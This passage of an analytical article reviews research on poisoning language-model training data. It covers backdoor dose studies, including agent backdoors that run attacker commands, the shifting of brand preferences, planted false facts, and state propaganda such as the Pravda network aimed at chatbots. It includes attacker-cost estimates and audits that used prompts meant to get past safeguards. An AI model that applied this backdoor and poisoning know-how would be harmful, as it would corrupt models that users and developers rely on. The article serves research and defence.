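For a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard 12 billion tokens for its size, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. That percentage was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The number of documents therefore predicts the attack's success much better than their percentage of the training data does.

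In a second experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on text that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But models needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Poisoned text scattered over the web would rarely be bunched like this.

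The 250-document result is strong evidence about triggered gibberish at these sizes, but it has limits. The largest training set was less than a fiftieth the size of FineWeb. The documents also did not pass through a curation pipeline, which might have removed pages full of random tokens.

A more complicated behaviour seems to need a larger dose. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any one attempt contained the command. These are their results for a 4-billion-parameter model with the less effective of two kinds of trigger:

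| Poison rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% |

The lowest dose was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 420,000, spread over ten times as many documents. The effect was detectable because the model never produced the command without the trigger, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. Each row comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the odd order of the last two figures to noise, which can be considerable. At 0.1%, the average over three runs was 10.5%, about half the figure in the table.

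The other kind of trigger worked far better. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion model. In the largest model, the choice of trigger alone changed the success rate about ninefold, so no single number of poisoned documents applies to backdoors in general.

### What survives post-training

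Souly and colleagues tested base models for gibberish output, but most people use models that have gone through post-training. If post-training removed whatever an attacker had planted, the amount of altered text needed to change a base model would matter much less.

Zhang and colleagues had already studied this with models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. After poisoned pretraining, they trained each model on examples of helpful and safe conversations, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. None of the post-training data was poisoned. They tried four planted effects, each at a poison rate of 0.1%:

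| Planted effect | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

An effect "persisted" if the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly counters the one effect that didn't persist. Even for that effect, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the prompt contained the trigger, which clean models did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, so a more capable model might learn it.

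They then reduced the share of altered text in the gibberish attack, the most effective of the four. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. A rate of 0.001% (1 million tokens) still had a clear effect, but 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) did not. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 420,000 tokens but failed with 100 documents, or about 170,000 tokens. The threshold for this behaviour is therefore in the same range in both studies, although one measured it after post-training and the other before.

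Post-training can even make a backdoor more effective. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the base models rarely showed the planted behaviour because they had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. After the first stage of post-training taught them the format, the more effective trigger worked 92.0% of the time in the largest model, and it still worked 92.7% of the time after two more stages of clean training.

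More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models without any poison, the behaviour slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they compared only three mixtures and didn't claim a rule. An attacker on the web can't choose when a model trains on a page, so the amount of clean text that follows planted text will vary widely.

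All these models are small compared with the ones people use, and a full-scale test would cost too much for most researchers. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a similar step. The model's developers put 50 harmless test conversations into the pretraining corpus, each of them twice, and published the texts so that researchers could check whether such behaviours persist through realistic post-training. The same total, 100 insertions, was too small in Souly and colleagues' experiments, although a different behaviour may have a different threshold.

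### Shifting a preference

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned text could make a model favour one company over its rival, the effect that a marketer or propagandist is likely to want. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and picked one company in each pair to promote. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen company for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

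They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, with about 40 tokens per parameter. Separate models received poison about one pair at a rate of 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. The score is how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted side than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, compared with a clean model of the same size:

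| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

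In the largest base model, the highest dose raised the score by 19.0 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. A hundredth of that dose still added 11.2 points. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, then removed most of the effect, leaving gains of 2.6 points at the highest dose and 2.3 at the lower one.

The remaining shifts are so small that they may be partly noise. Each score is based on 20 test questions for each of three pairs, and in the two largest models higher doses did not reliably leave larger shifts. But all fifteen shifts after instruction tuning are positive, which would be surprising if the poison had no lasting effect.

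At the highest dose, the table also shows that the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after instruction tuning, while the largest kept 14%, so larger models are not always easier to poison. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, became stronger with model size at every stage. The difference may be due to the backdoor's trigger, because ordinary post-training data rarely contains a trigger and so does little to change how the model responds to one. Such data often includes questions that ask for a comparison or recommendation.

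The effect also depended on the poison's format. The results above come from text written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Graf and colleagues also tried plain questions and answers without labels, which look more like real comments. In the largest base model, this version worked almost as well, adding 18.2 points at the highest dose, but its effect disappeared after instruction tuning (−0.3 points).

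These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poisoned text does not explain the disagreement, because Graf and colleagues put up to 52 million tokens into a single comparison, while Zhang and colleagues used about 1 million for each of 100 comparisons. The two teams used different post-training data, which may determine how much of a planted preference remains. If so, results from one open training recipe may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

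### Whether 250 comments would be enough

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were much longer than the comments Graf and colleagues have in mind. A rough calculation, which neither team made, shows how much the difference in length matters.

A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, at the usual rate of four tokens to three English words. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the lowest dose was 0.001% of 52 billion tokens, or 520,000 tokens, and

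520,000 / 50 ≈ 10,000 comments

The 520,000 tokens that shifted the base model's preference by 11.2 points are close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but spreading them across comments would take about 40 times as many insertions. A set of 250 comments contains only 12,500 tokens. The smallest amount used in any of the preference experiments was about twice that, and it added 3.0 points in the 65-million-parameter model before instruction tuning. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't transfer to comments that promote a brand.

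With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, placing 10,400 comments would require trying about 8 million pages and posting on the roughly 270,000 that have comments, about 40 times the earlier estimate for 250 documents. Such a campaign could conceivably be automated, but site owners would notice it much more easily, and instruction tuning would mostly remove the resulting shift.

The estimate for a larger corpus depends on whether a model's preferences change with the number of altered tokens or with their share of the corpus. If they change with the share, the attacker would need 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens, which is 150 million tokens, or 3 million comments. To place that many, the attacker would have to try to comment on 2.3 billion pages, about as many as a monthly crawl contains.

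Graf and colleagues' results can help to settle this, because some of their models received similar amounts of poison at very different rates. In each row of the next table, the larger model had roughly ten times as much training text, so its poison rate was a tenth of the smaller model's:

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift in smaller base model | Shift in larger base model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 280,000 | +9.5 (65 million parameters) | +11.1 (709 million) |
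| 520,000 to 600,000 | +16.0 (150 million) | +11.2 (1.3 billion) |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | +18.6 (65 million) | +17.6 (709 million) |
| 5.2 to 6.0 million | +20.1 (150 million) | +18.7 (1.3 billion) |

The shifts in each row are fairly close, despite the tenfold difference in poisoning rate. Models with the same low rate of 0.001% shifted by anywhere from 3.0 to 11.2 points. In these base models, then, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift better than the rate does. The last two rows add little evidence for this, because shifts seem to level off at around 20 points.

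This result doesn't fit the argument about competing text. One possible reason is that ordinary web pages seldom compare these brands explicitly, so m stays small even in a corpus ten times as large. Another is that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution. Models and training sets grew together in these experiments, so the results are consistent with either explanation. If the first is right, changing a model's preference on a much-discussed subject, such as a major party's presidential candidate, should take far more text than changing its preference on an obscure product.

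### False answers and false decisions

A model that assigns a higher probability to a false or biased sentence won't necessarily use it in other tasks. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight existing models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same number of true statements. In direct answers, the models trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

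The models then played a game in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities. Compared with truthful training, false training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The increase was small partly because the rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model chose the false side only 42.4% of the time after false training, compared with about 28% after truthful training.

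The false statements could also affect a model that still answered direct questions correctly. With 500 false statements per capital instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet the countries they got right accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. In those countries, the false statements had made the false capital almost as probable as the true one. Testing only with direct questions can therefore overestimate the effect of planted text in one case and miss it in another.

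Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After models were trained on 100 short passages from such posts, 15 of the 36 texts they generated about the fires contained claims of arson arrests. The figure was 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

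Those 100 passages contained about 4,500 tokens, far less than any amount Graf and colleagues used. But they made up 1.76% of a short extra round of training on a finished model, with little clean text to dilute them. The same passages scattered through pretraining would presumably have much less effect. Results varied between runs, from 2 false claims in 12 texts to 8 in 12.

In the best-known experiment on false facts, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset to simulate a poisoning attack. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site about patient safety. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training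 data". The result fits the other findings on beliefs, but the summary doesn't give the amount, so it doesn't show whether medical claims need more or less text than brand preferences.

### General loss of quality

A model can learn false facts with little effect on its other abilities. Tian and Rizoiu trained one of their models on false capitals and a copy of it on the true ones. On an exam of 14,042 questions on many subjects, the first model's score dropped by 4.4 points and the copy's by 4.1, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the false content. Backdoors can be just as hard to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

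To find out when poison does lower general quality, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with higher poison rates than the backdoor studies used. The poison was either gibberish or text that switched to French. They then measured each model's perplexity on clean text and compared it with that of an unpoisoned twin:

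Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.1 means that perplexity rose by 10%. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much diluting the poison helps. If the poison rate falls to a tenth, the damage falls by a factor of 10ᵃ.

Smooth theory predicts that a = 2. The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter θ. Near its best value θ₀, the loss on clean text looks like the bottom of a bowl, and moving the parameter by a small distance δ adds ½hδ², where h is the curvature of the bowl. Poison tilts the bowl slightly, with a slope of εg. Training now settles at the minimum of

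½hδ² + εgδ

which lies at δ = −εg/h. The parameter has moved in proportion to the poison rate. Putting this value into ½hδ² gives the damage to clean performance:

½h(εg/h)² = ε²g² / (2h)

Halving the amount of poisoned text therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of parameters, provided that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction.

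The exponents they fitted to real models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the length of training. To see what a smaller exponent means, suppose that a poison rate of 1% raises perplexity by 10%:

| Exponent | Damage at 1% poison | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |

If damage grows with the square of the amount of poison, a developer can almost ignore very small amounts, but if it grows with the square root, removing 99% of the poison still leaves a tenth of the damage.

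Halder and colleagues explain the lower exponents by the rare patterns in language and the limited length of training. In some directions the bowl is almost flat, so h is tiny and even a weak pull from the poison can move the parameters a long way. Training stops before the model has settled in these directions. The longer it runs, the more the model learns from clean text there, but the more influence the poison gains too. If the remaining clean error shrinks with training time at a rate set by β and the poison's influence grows at a rate set by γ, then at the point where the two balance, the exponent is

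a = 2β / (β + γ)

For example, a is 1.33 when β = 2 and γ = 1. It approaches 2 only when the clean error shrinks much faster than the poison's influence grows.

A simplified, exactly solvable model shows why rare subjects are vulnerable. When each feature of the data had many clean examples, the exponent was 1 in one typical setting. When each had only a few, it dropped to 0.5, because a single poisoned example could outweigh the clean ones. The results for the simplified model are proven and agree with simulations, but applying them to language models requires further assumptions about training, which the researchers say have not yet been established.

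Anyone who wants to lower a model's general quality therefore needs enough text to make up a meaningful share of the whole corpus. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, a poison rate of 0.1% would take about 300 million comments and, with the exponents in the table, would raise perplexity by between 0.1% and 3.2%. The perplexity figures assume that 1% poison does 10% damage. Ordinary-looking junk might do more harm than the poison in the experiments, because Halder and colleagues put the same trigger into every poisoned text. A model could learn to treat those texts as a separate kind of writing and keep its predictions for everything else mostly intact.

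## State propaganda aimed at chatbots

A government can get thousands of documents into a training corpus more easily than someone who can only comment on other people's pages, because it can run its own websites and publish as much as it likes. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites that publish millions of articles a year and have very few readers. Many researchers suspect that the operators intend the articles for language models. There is much less evidence on whether the network has changed any model.

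### What the network publishes

The first detailed account is *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation. VIGINUM found 193 related sites. The oldest date from 2013 and mostly carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers there, and in June 2023 they launched five for Western countries, with names such as pravda-fr and pravda-en. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later investigated the network with the Finnish company CheckFirst. Its report, *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

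Software fills the sites entirely with material copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official bodies, which it translates automatically. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column". In less than three months of 2023, the five Western sites published 152,464 articles.

By March 2025 the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard is a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It took the figure of 3.6 million from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by a US non-profit, where it is an estimate rather than a count. The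 project looked at ten of the network's 97 distinct sites for 48 hours each in January and February 2025 and found an average of 213.4 articles per site. For the whole network over a year, that gives

213.4 × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million

The project's multiplication gave a slightly lower figure, "more than 3.6 million". This is a yearly rate based on early 2025, not a total for 2024. It is very uncertain because one Serbian-language site published over half of the sampled articles, and without that site the estimate would drop to about 2 million. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined, so the project thinks its estimate is too low. In its announcement of the report, it used the lower figure of "at least 3 million".

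The network has few readers. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and in two days of January it published more than three times that many articles. The typical visit lasted half a minute. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. By comparison, the website of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, has 14.4 million visitors a month, according to NewsGuard.

### Whether models are the intended audience

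The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites are probably meant for software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass publication intended to make language models repeat a message. Because the definition includes intent, traffic figures can only be indirect evidence of LLM grooming.

The project's main argument is that the sites serve people very badly. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. Russian propagandists can build a pleasant website, as RT's shows, and they spend money on attracting readers when they want them, but nobody seems to be trying to do that for Pravda. However, the operators optimise its pages for search engines, and the English site has a sitemap, a list of page addresses that makes it easy for crawlers to copy the whole site.

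John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a roundtable in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard interprets this as describing the network's strategy, but does not report that he had any role in running the sites.

Other explanations fit most of this evidence equally well. Website owners gave search engines sitemaps long before chatbots existed. The project notes that the first Western domain dates from February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the operators had been building similar sites for a decade and had expanded the previous year because of the war, so they may have turned to Ukraine's allies without thinking about AI.

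Cheap automation can explain the bad pages. Once software does the copying and translating, adding a site costs almost nothing, and whoever pays for the network may care about the number of articles rather than the number of readers. According to *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article, some observers believe the aim was to signal Russian influence to the West. The American Sunlight Project itself lists two other motives, which it considers compatible with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites pick up their stories, or to show people the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim more believable.

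The network's method is also an inefficient way to get into training data. Posting one article on dozens of sites adds little to a corpus whose builders remove duplicates, as the Olmo team did, although translations would remain. On this evidence, the operators very probably want machines to find their pages, but they may be targeting search engines rather than language models. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot that searches the web, because a page that ranks well in search can end up in its answers.

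### Two audits and their results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, for example that Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social media platform Truth Social. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question about whether it was true ("innocent"), as a request for details that assumed it was true ("leading"), and as an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions meant to get around its safeguards.

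On 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a smaller test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard. Another three were about claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as 13 laboratories in Armenia where the Pentagon supposedly develops biological weapons.

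| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, three styles) | 13 neutral questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stated it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirmed it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12.4% | 8.2% |

NewsGuard found that the chatbots refuted the claim in another 48.2% of answers and gave no real answer in 18.2%. Both audits found that chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda network. Their results differ almost sevenfold on how often chatbots repeat false claims, but much less on how often chatbots link to Pravda.

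### How the prompts produce the difference

Every question in the second audit was neutral, and each came with a request for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which may itself have encouraged the chatbots to check. Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral. NewsGuard didn't break its results down by style, but we can work out what would reconcile them with the other audit. Of its 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim, and 150 answers belonged to each style. If the neutral questions had failed only 5% of the time, they would account for 7.5 of the 151. The other two styles would then have failed at a rate of

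(151 − 7.5) / 300 ≈ 48%

A chatbot from early 2025 could quite plausibly go along with a false premise or a request for misinformation about half the time, so the two headline figures don't contradict each other.

They probably don't fit that neatly, though, because chatbots answered some neutral questions in NewsGuard's audit badly. Asked whether fighters of the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian unit, had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited Pravda. The story came from a staged video.

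Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. In the second audit, 30 answers linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim. Ten of these mentioned conflicting reports and another ten described the claim as unverified, and NewsGuard's rules might have counted some of those 20 as misinformation. Counting all 20 would have raised the rate only from 5% to 10%, so scoring can't explain most of the gap unless many answers without Pravda links were similarly vague.

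The delay may have helped the chatbots too. NewsGuard's report had already listed the five borrowed claims as false, so a chatbot that searched for them in April could find the report.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones. A more serious problem is that malign prompts test the chatbot's safeguards rather than the network's influence. A chatbot that complies when told to write an article claiming that Zelensky stole money has repeated the claim, whether or not Pravda ever published it. To measure influence, NewsGuard would have needed to test similar false claims that the network had not spread, and it tested none. Its closest comparison is an audit from mid-2024, in which chatbots repeated claims from Dougan's fake local news sites 32% of the time. That is nearly the same rate as for Pravda, so about a third may be how often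 chatbots failed this kind of test regardless of the operation, although Pravda may have spread some of Dougan's claims as well.

NewsGuard has good reason to include leading questions in its prompts, because people who have already heard a rumour ask them. Someone who types "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" should be told that he didn't, but six of the ten chatbots gave a reason for the supposed ban. An audit with only neutral yes-or-no questions would miss this failure. NewsGuard is also right that linking to a site can lend it credibility even when the answer rejects the site's claim. One chatbot correctly denied that Trump had closed a military base in Greece, then listed three Pravda articles as sources.

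The second audit's average was low, but the chatbots differed widely. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, which is 27% of all its answers, while Grok-2 gave six and the other two chatbots none. The 416 answers are also less informative than the same number of separate questions would be, because each question was repeated. Copilot cited Pravda all eight times for three of the questions, so those 24 answers are closer to three observations.

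### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, a term from search engine research for subjects on which little reliable text exists. A search about the war in general returns thousands of articles from established newspapers, with Pravda's far down the list. But if a user asks about 13 laboratories in Armenia, the only matching pages may come from whoever invented the laboratories.

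All 34 links to Pravda came from the questions on obscure claims, 20 of them from questions the researchers had modelled on Pravda's stories. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. VIGINUM had seen the same pattern on Google in October 2023, when Pravda's French site did not appear among the first results for "France Ukraine" but came top for "leader palestine syndicate".

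Alyukov and colleagues argue that this counts against grooming, because a successful campaign should have produced links for all kinds of questions. That doesn't follow, since a campaign that floods the web will succeed first on subjects that few other sources cover, and a network that copies everything from hundreds of sources will fill many of these data voids without looking for them. A data void explains how a false story gets into an answer, while grooming is a claim about why somebody published it, so both can be true of the same article. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids on purpose, but they would expect it to concentrate on obscure subjects, and Pravda also copies stories on mainstream ones. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, though not against flooding. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly distinguishes deliberate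 grooming from cases where a story has passed through so many fringe sites that chatbots pick it up by accident.

A data void doesn't explain every false answer either. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never linked to Pravda. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or guessed. The researchers consider guessing unlikely to be the main cause, since several chatbots made the same mistakes and none invented web addresses. They didn't test this, however.

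Neither audit shows an effect on training. All four chatbots in the second audit could search the web, and the links in both audits show that some chatbots had fetched Pravda's pages. The article that one chatbot cited for the burned effigy was dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, so the model almost certainly hadn't learned the story in pretraining. The audits mostly measured retrieval, and blocking the sites would end that influence only until new sites appeared.

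### Propaganda in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, was the first public attempt to trace the network's content into training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for propaganda from several state-linked operations, then tested whether the large language model Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorised any of it. Meta released this model without post-training, and its training data ends in December 2023.

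| Material | What Common Crawl held | Whether the model could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not tested, as most of it is too recent |
| RT article of January 2023 on laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
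| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms | Pages without their text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with their text | Yes, one almost word for word |

The clearest result is the growth in the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl's archive. DFRLab thinks the crawler began to treat the site as more important in late 2024, which would fit Common Crawl's practice of fetching more pages from better-connected sites. The site is growing much faster than the part of it that the archive holds.

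Forty thousand pages is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 billion in each monthly crawl, and curation would remove most of them. At Olmo 3's overall rate of one in eighty, 500 would reach the training mix. The true number could be several times higher or lower, because English pages are kept more often than average and copied articles less often. A few hundred articles would be a small share of the training text on a subject like the war in Ukraine, but could be nearly all of it on the laboratories in Armenia. The argument about data voids therefore applies to training as well as to search, and more strongly in languages with little other text. DFRLab's count covers only the English site.

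DFRLab goes further and predicts that this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russia. It cites the 250-document result, but that result was about making a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, not about changing what it says about a war.

Pravda's stories might also reach training data through Wikipedia. An earlier DFRLab investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost half were on Russian-language pages and another 30% on Ukrainian-language ones. Text extraction usually discards a link's address but keeps the sentence that the link supports. If an editor has written that sentence in their own words from Pravda's version of an event, a filter that blocks Pravda's sites won't remove it from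 the Wikipedia data. DFRLab did not measure how many of the sentences were false.

Common Crawl missed Glassbridge's news articles because a script adds them only after a browser has opened the page. It misses automated advertisements for the same reason. DFRLab found no article text in any of the pages it checked. The firms presumably chose this design because it looks modern. Press releases on the same sites don't depend on scripts, and Common Crawl archived them normally.

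### What a completed article can show

In the text-completion test, a researcher gives a base model the opening sentence of an article and lets it continue. If the model has memorised the article, the rest of the article is the most likely continuation. A chatbot is less suitable because, after post-training, it tends to respond to the sentence rather than continue it.

A long exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training. The probability of producing a particular passage of k tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

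P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a model has never seen an article but can guess each token correctly half the time, which would be good for news prose. Its chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Stock phrases and well-known quotations are easier to guess, so a careful test would include similar articles published after the model's training data ends. DFRLab doesn't report such a comparison, or how many articles it tried.

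The match doesn't identify the page the model learned from. Other sites may have copied the RT article, and Meta may have got it from its own crawl. The same is true of the press release that the model completed, in which a Chinese state broadcaster announced a documentary on the Iraq War. Companies send press releases to many websites at once, so identical copies are common, and repetition makes a model memorise a text. The model could also reproduce telephone numbers and addresses from announcements by Glassbridge-linked firms. These details barely count as propaganda, but they show that some of this text had passed Meta's filters.

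A model that can continue RT's story about American laboratories may still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories made weapons, because it was also trained on the rebuttals. DFRLab didn't report asking Llama that question. To show that memorising propaganda changes a model's answers, a researcher would have to test both the memorisation and the answers, and ideally compare the model with one trained without the articles.

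A failed completion is harder to interpret, because a model can learn from a text it has seen once without being able to recite it. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as proof that getting into Common Crawl is not enough to get into a model. This is true in general, because filtering removes so much of a crawl, but the test can't establish it for these pages. The RT article appears at least 17 times in the archive, while the 10,000 Doppelgänger pages may be mostly different articles that the crawler saved once or twice. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

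DFRLab could not run a useful test on Pravda because the network published most of its articles after December 2023. Some were earlier, including the 152,464 that VIGINUM counted in summer 2023, but DFRLab does not report trying to get a model to complete them. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a model learned anything from the network in training. A large base model with more recent training data would make the test possible.

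### Government contracts

Researchers have to infer Pravda's intention from the design of its sites, but in Israel's case the intention is written in a contract. In August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who had worked on Donald Trump's first two presidential campaigns. American law requires people who try to influence the US public for a foreign government to register and disclose their contracts. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, found that the $6 million contract included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

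The contract also required 50 million views a month, with at least 80% of the content made for young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the contract included monthly search optimisation and that the firm set up at least 11 websites, with names such as Fact Signal, Paxpoint and Truth About Iran. Each presents itself as a separate organisation but carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of Israel. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) reports that within days of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, the sites were publishing coordinated articles that described the strikes as a possible liberation for Iranians.

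Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false Iranian claims, openly and within the law. The disclosure notice sets this work apart from Pravda, whose sites hide who runs them. But the notice only helps chatbot users if the chatbot passes it on, which chatbots don't do reliably. When DFRLab got ChatGPT and Gemini to use Pravda's content in 2025, the chatbots did not mention the network's links to Russia, even though their own sources included reports that proved those links.

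A December 2025 update raised the contract to $9 million, and by May 2026 the firm had received over $15 million through the media company Havas, according to The Intercept (2026). In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. It is unclear how much of this money was for work on chatbots. The June filing calls the payments "Digital Advertising", describes their purpose as a national campaign against antisemitism and doesn't mention AI. Some of the earlier money went to radio advertising and a mass texting campaign.

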